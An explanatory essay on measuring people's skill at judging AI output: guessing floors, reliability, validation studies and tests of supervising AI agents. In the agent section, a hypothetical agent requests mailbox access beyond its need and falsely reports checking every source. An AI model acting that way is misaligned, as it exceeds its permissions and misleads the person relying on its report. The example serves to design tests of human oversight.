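This is the three-parameter model that test developers use to allow for guessing on multiple-choice questions, except that the floor is the AI's success rate instead of the chance of a lucky guess. Suppose one person has a 20% chance of doing the human part and another has an 80% chance. With no floor, their chances of passing differ by 60 percentage points. With a floor of .50, the weaker person passes 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%, a difference of only 30 points.

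The task therefore measures skill less precisely. Peh and colleagues show that it provides a share 1 − *c*/*P*(*θ*) of the information it would provide without a floor. For a person with a 50% chance of doing the human part, *P* is (1 + *c*)/2, so the share is (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*). A test needs (1 + *c*)/(1 − *c*) times as many tasks to be equally precise for such people. A test that would need 20 tasks with no floor needs 25 if the floor is .10, and 60 if it is .50.

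Test developers can estimate the floor before anyone takes the test by repeatedly giving the AI the task and marking its output. If the true floor were .10, the chance that *n* attempts would all fail is .9^*n*, which first drops below 5% at 29 attempts. So 29 failures in a row show with 95% confidence that the floor is below .10, while five show only that it is below .45.

Plain copying may not be the best lazy strategy. People could paste in a task piece by piece, or pass on each new message as it arrives. In simulations by Peh and colleagues, ten of 16 tasks required enough work to defeat plain copying, but only three of those ten held up in every condition against the strongest lazy strategies the researchers could construct.

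The simulations also suggest that planting errors in a draft does little to stop people from using AI to pass the test. When the AI received a faulty draft together with its source, it corrected all the errors every time. A person could therefore pass an error-checking task by pasting both into a chatbot and asking it to find the mistakes. That may be a good habit at work, and a company that cares only about the finished document could reasonably give it full marks. But the score would show only that the AI could find the errors, not whether the person would have thought to ask without being told to look for errors, or could have judged the AI's corrections.

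Peh and colleagues deal with this by locking the finished work, switching off the AI and asking people about what they submitted. The office worker might have to say which figures in her application came from the council report. Her answer counts as right if it correctly describes her application, even if the application is wrong, because the marks for the work already reflect the mistake. This shows whether she knows what she submitted, though fluent readers and writers may have an advantage.

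If a task relies on the AI making a particular mistake, a new model can change the task's floor, so developers have to re-estimate it after every model change. Small changes to the task can also change the floor. When Peh and colleagues added six facts to one task to close gaps in its materials, the AI made the necessary mistake in four of ten attempts, down from nine. By their formula, that would raise the floor from about .10 to .60, although the task was no different for a person.

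Peh and colleagues work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test of this kind. All their evidence comes from simulation, and they ran about 700 copying attempts with a single model. In a later check of their marking rules, one of 155 copied answers reached the passing standard, but they had already revised the tasks until copying failed with the same model. Their routine screening uses five attempts per task, which by their own calculation is too few to establish a low floor. The mathematics doesn't depend on these simulations, but it does assume that people either do the human part or copy, and many real people will do something in between.

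The floor is a much smaller problem when people judge fixed replies in a supervised room with no chatbot. Someone who accepts every reply gets a d′ of about zero. A practical measure could therefore base most of its scores on fixed replies and add a few live tasks to test how people handle a conversation.

### Checking scores against later conduct

The validation study should start by giving the same people the test twice, a few weeks apart. The second test should contain different errors of similar difficulty, because anyone who learned that the council report was invented will remember it. McCormac, Calic and colleagues measured this retest reliability for the HAIS-Q. They also tried out "over-claiming" items to identify people who exaggerate. Such items could be useful in any questionnaire given alongside the test.

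The measure would also need to give each person several different tasks. Suppose that lasting differences between people have a variance of 1, and that differences due to the particular task and to chance together have a variance of 3. The average over *n* tasks then has a reliability of 1 ÷ (1 + 3/*n*), which is .25 for one task, .57 for four and .80 for twelve. An hour of several short pieces of work would therefore measure a person more reliably than an hour spent on one long funding application.

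The tasks should include output from more than one AI system, or the score may partly reflect familiarity with one chatbot's typical mistakes. Some participants should know the kind of work the tasks involve. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. An accountant checking real AI output about tax may behave differently from a volunteer judging hotel reviews.

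To measure incremental validity, the study would include rival predictors, such as subject knowledge and reasoning ability. It should not exclude everyone who fails an attention check, though this is a common way to clean online data. *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (2021) argues that careless people belong in the sample for phishing research, and they belong in this one too. They may let the most errors through, so excluding them could make AI use look safer than it is.

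Researchers should also check that the test works the same way for different groups. An error hidden in a long legal sentence may be harder to find for someone reading in a second language, even if she is just as good at judging AI output. Researchers can check for this by comparing people with the same total score. If 70% of native speakers and 50% of others at the same score catch an error, the native speakers' odds of catching it are 2.3 times as high. Unless the job requires reading such sentences, the researchers should rewrite the item or drop it.

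The hardest part is observing how people behave months after the test. With participants' consent, researchers could collect a sample of the documents participants wrote with AI three and six months later. Reviewers who don't know the test scores would compare the AI's output with the final documents, then count how many of the AI's errors participants corrected and how much good material they discarded. Counting only the errors in each document would be misleading, because heavy users would have more errors and people with a better chatbot would have fewer, even if they all checked equally carefully.

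This outcome is much closer to the skill than the malicious software in Canfield and colleagues' logs, so it is a fairer check of the test. If the scores still don't predict it, the test doesn't measure safer use, however reliable it is.

The number of people needed depends on how strongly scores correlate with later conduct. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* at the usual level of significance, the approximate formula is:

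*n* = (2.80 ÷ atanh *r*)² + 3

The function atanh *r* (the inverse hyperbolic tangent) is almost equal to *r* when *r* is small.

| Correlation with later conduct | Chance that a person in the top half on the test is in the top half on conduct | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 53% | 783 |
| .20 | 56% | 194 |
| .30 | 60% | 85 |

These sample sizes count only the people who stay until the end of the study. If 30% leave before the follow-up, a study that needs 783 people must recruit about 1,120. Unreliable measures raise the required numbers further. With a reliability of .80 for the test and .40 for the measure of later behaviour, a true correlation of .20 would appear as about .11, and detecting it would take about 610 people.

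Comparing groups would take many more participants. If the test correlated with conduct at .20 in one group and .10 in another, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to detect the difference. A single employer or university department probably couldn't recruit that many, so several would have to run the same study and pool their data.

### Work done by AI agents

People who use AI agents have to control what the AI does as well as judge what it writes. Suppose the office worker asks an agent to gather the figures, update the application and email it to two partners. The agent requests access to her whole mailbox, although it only needs to send two messages. Later it reports that it checked every figure against its source, but its log shows it opened only two of the nine sources. To use the agent safely, she has to limit its access and read the log before the application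 goes out. A high score for judging chatbot replies wouldn't show that she would do either.

Verí lists other decisions that a test of agent use should cover: noticing when new information has made the agent's plan wrong, returning to an earlier version that worked when repairing the current one would be riskier, and having the work reviewed separately from the process that produced it. Verí found no validated test for individuals that covers the full set, although some instruments cover parts of it.

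Scoring only dangerous choices would reward people who never let an agent do anything. A fair test would include requests for access the agent needs and for access it doesn't, along with true and false reports of finished work. Researchers could then calculate d′ for permissions and for checking reports, as they do for advice.

A behavioural test would probably have to plant the dangerous cases. Peh and colleagues simulated an agent that handled customers' messages overnight, including demands for refunds and fake instructions to cancel orders. The agent made no refunds or wrong cancellations, even when its instructions were a single line. With an agent that cautious, a careless person and a careful one would get the same result, so the test would have to record what access and instructions each had given it. This was one model in one simulation, so it doesn't show that agents are generally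 safe, but it does show that a test can't rely on them to make mistakes.

Test designers must also decide whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Verí suggests that it sometimes shouldn't, since knowing a lot about AI doesn't undo the harm of giving an agent permission to change files it should only read. A test could therefore require a pass in every area, but this makes competent people more likely to fail through bad luck. Someone with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent areas has only a 59% chance of passing them all. In simulated tests by Peh and colleagues, one careless slip failed the whole test when each area had a single task, but not when each had two. A leak of private information still failed its area. Strict rules are therefore fairer when they apply only to serious harm and each area has several tasks. Verí offers pass-every-area rules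 as a design for researchers to test, and nobody has yet shown that they lead to better decisions about people.

### Cost, coaching, ageing and blame

Such a measure would take a lot of time and work. Fifty replies at two minutes each take 100 minutes, and someone has to write the errors, confirm that the other replies are correct, and mark the results. But not everyone needs to take the full test. Several hundred people could take it together with a ten-minute quiz. If the quiz predicts their conduct nearly as well as the full test, employers can use it. If not, they can stop paying for the quiz. AI can also do some of the marking. Li and colleagues used a panel of AI judges to score how well people wrote prompts, and the scores correlated at .83 with human scores. Peh and colleagues warn that language models tend to favour their own text, so the marker should come from a different model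 family than the chatbot in the test.

If jobs depend on the scores, companies will sell coaching. Some of it would be welcome, because a person who learns to open a source before quoting it has learned a skill the test is meant to measure. Teaching people to be more suspicious in general wouldn't raise their scores much if the test also penalises rejecting correct answers. Coaching people to recognise the habits of particular test writers is a bigger threat, and developers would have to keep replacing the errors in the test. Researchers can measure the effect of coaching by giving it to a random half of a group and tracking everyone's later work. If coaching raises scores but not the number of errors people catch at work, a given score no longer indicates the same level of skill.

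The measure will also become outdated quickly. Developers can update it by replacing the AI replies with output from current systems while testing the same skill, such as comparing a claim with its source. They can link old and new versions by keeping some tasks in both, provided those tasks stay equally difficult. Even with these updates, a study with a six-month follow-up may report on an AI system that most people have stopped using, so researchers should test whether scores based on one system predict behaviour with a newer one. If they do, the measure can stay in use after the older system is replaced. Otherwise, each score should have an expiry date.

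A final objection is that testing users shifts blame away from the companies that make AI systems. If a funding application cites a report that a chatbot invented, the employer could point to the worker's low score, and the chatbot's maker could recommend more training. But researchers can use the same tasks to test products. They could randomly assign people a chatbot that links each claim to its source or one that doesn't, and publish how many errors people accept with each. If nearly everyone accepts the same error, differences between users explain little of the harm, and changing the product will probably do more good than retraining staff.

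An employer could still misuse individual scores despite that evidence. Test publishers should state which uses their validation supports. Using a score to plan someone's training requires much less evidence than using it to discipline them. Even a well-validated score only describes how a person usually handles AI output, so it can't establish who was at fault for one missed error, especially if the employer chose the chatbot and set a deadline that left no time to check.
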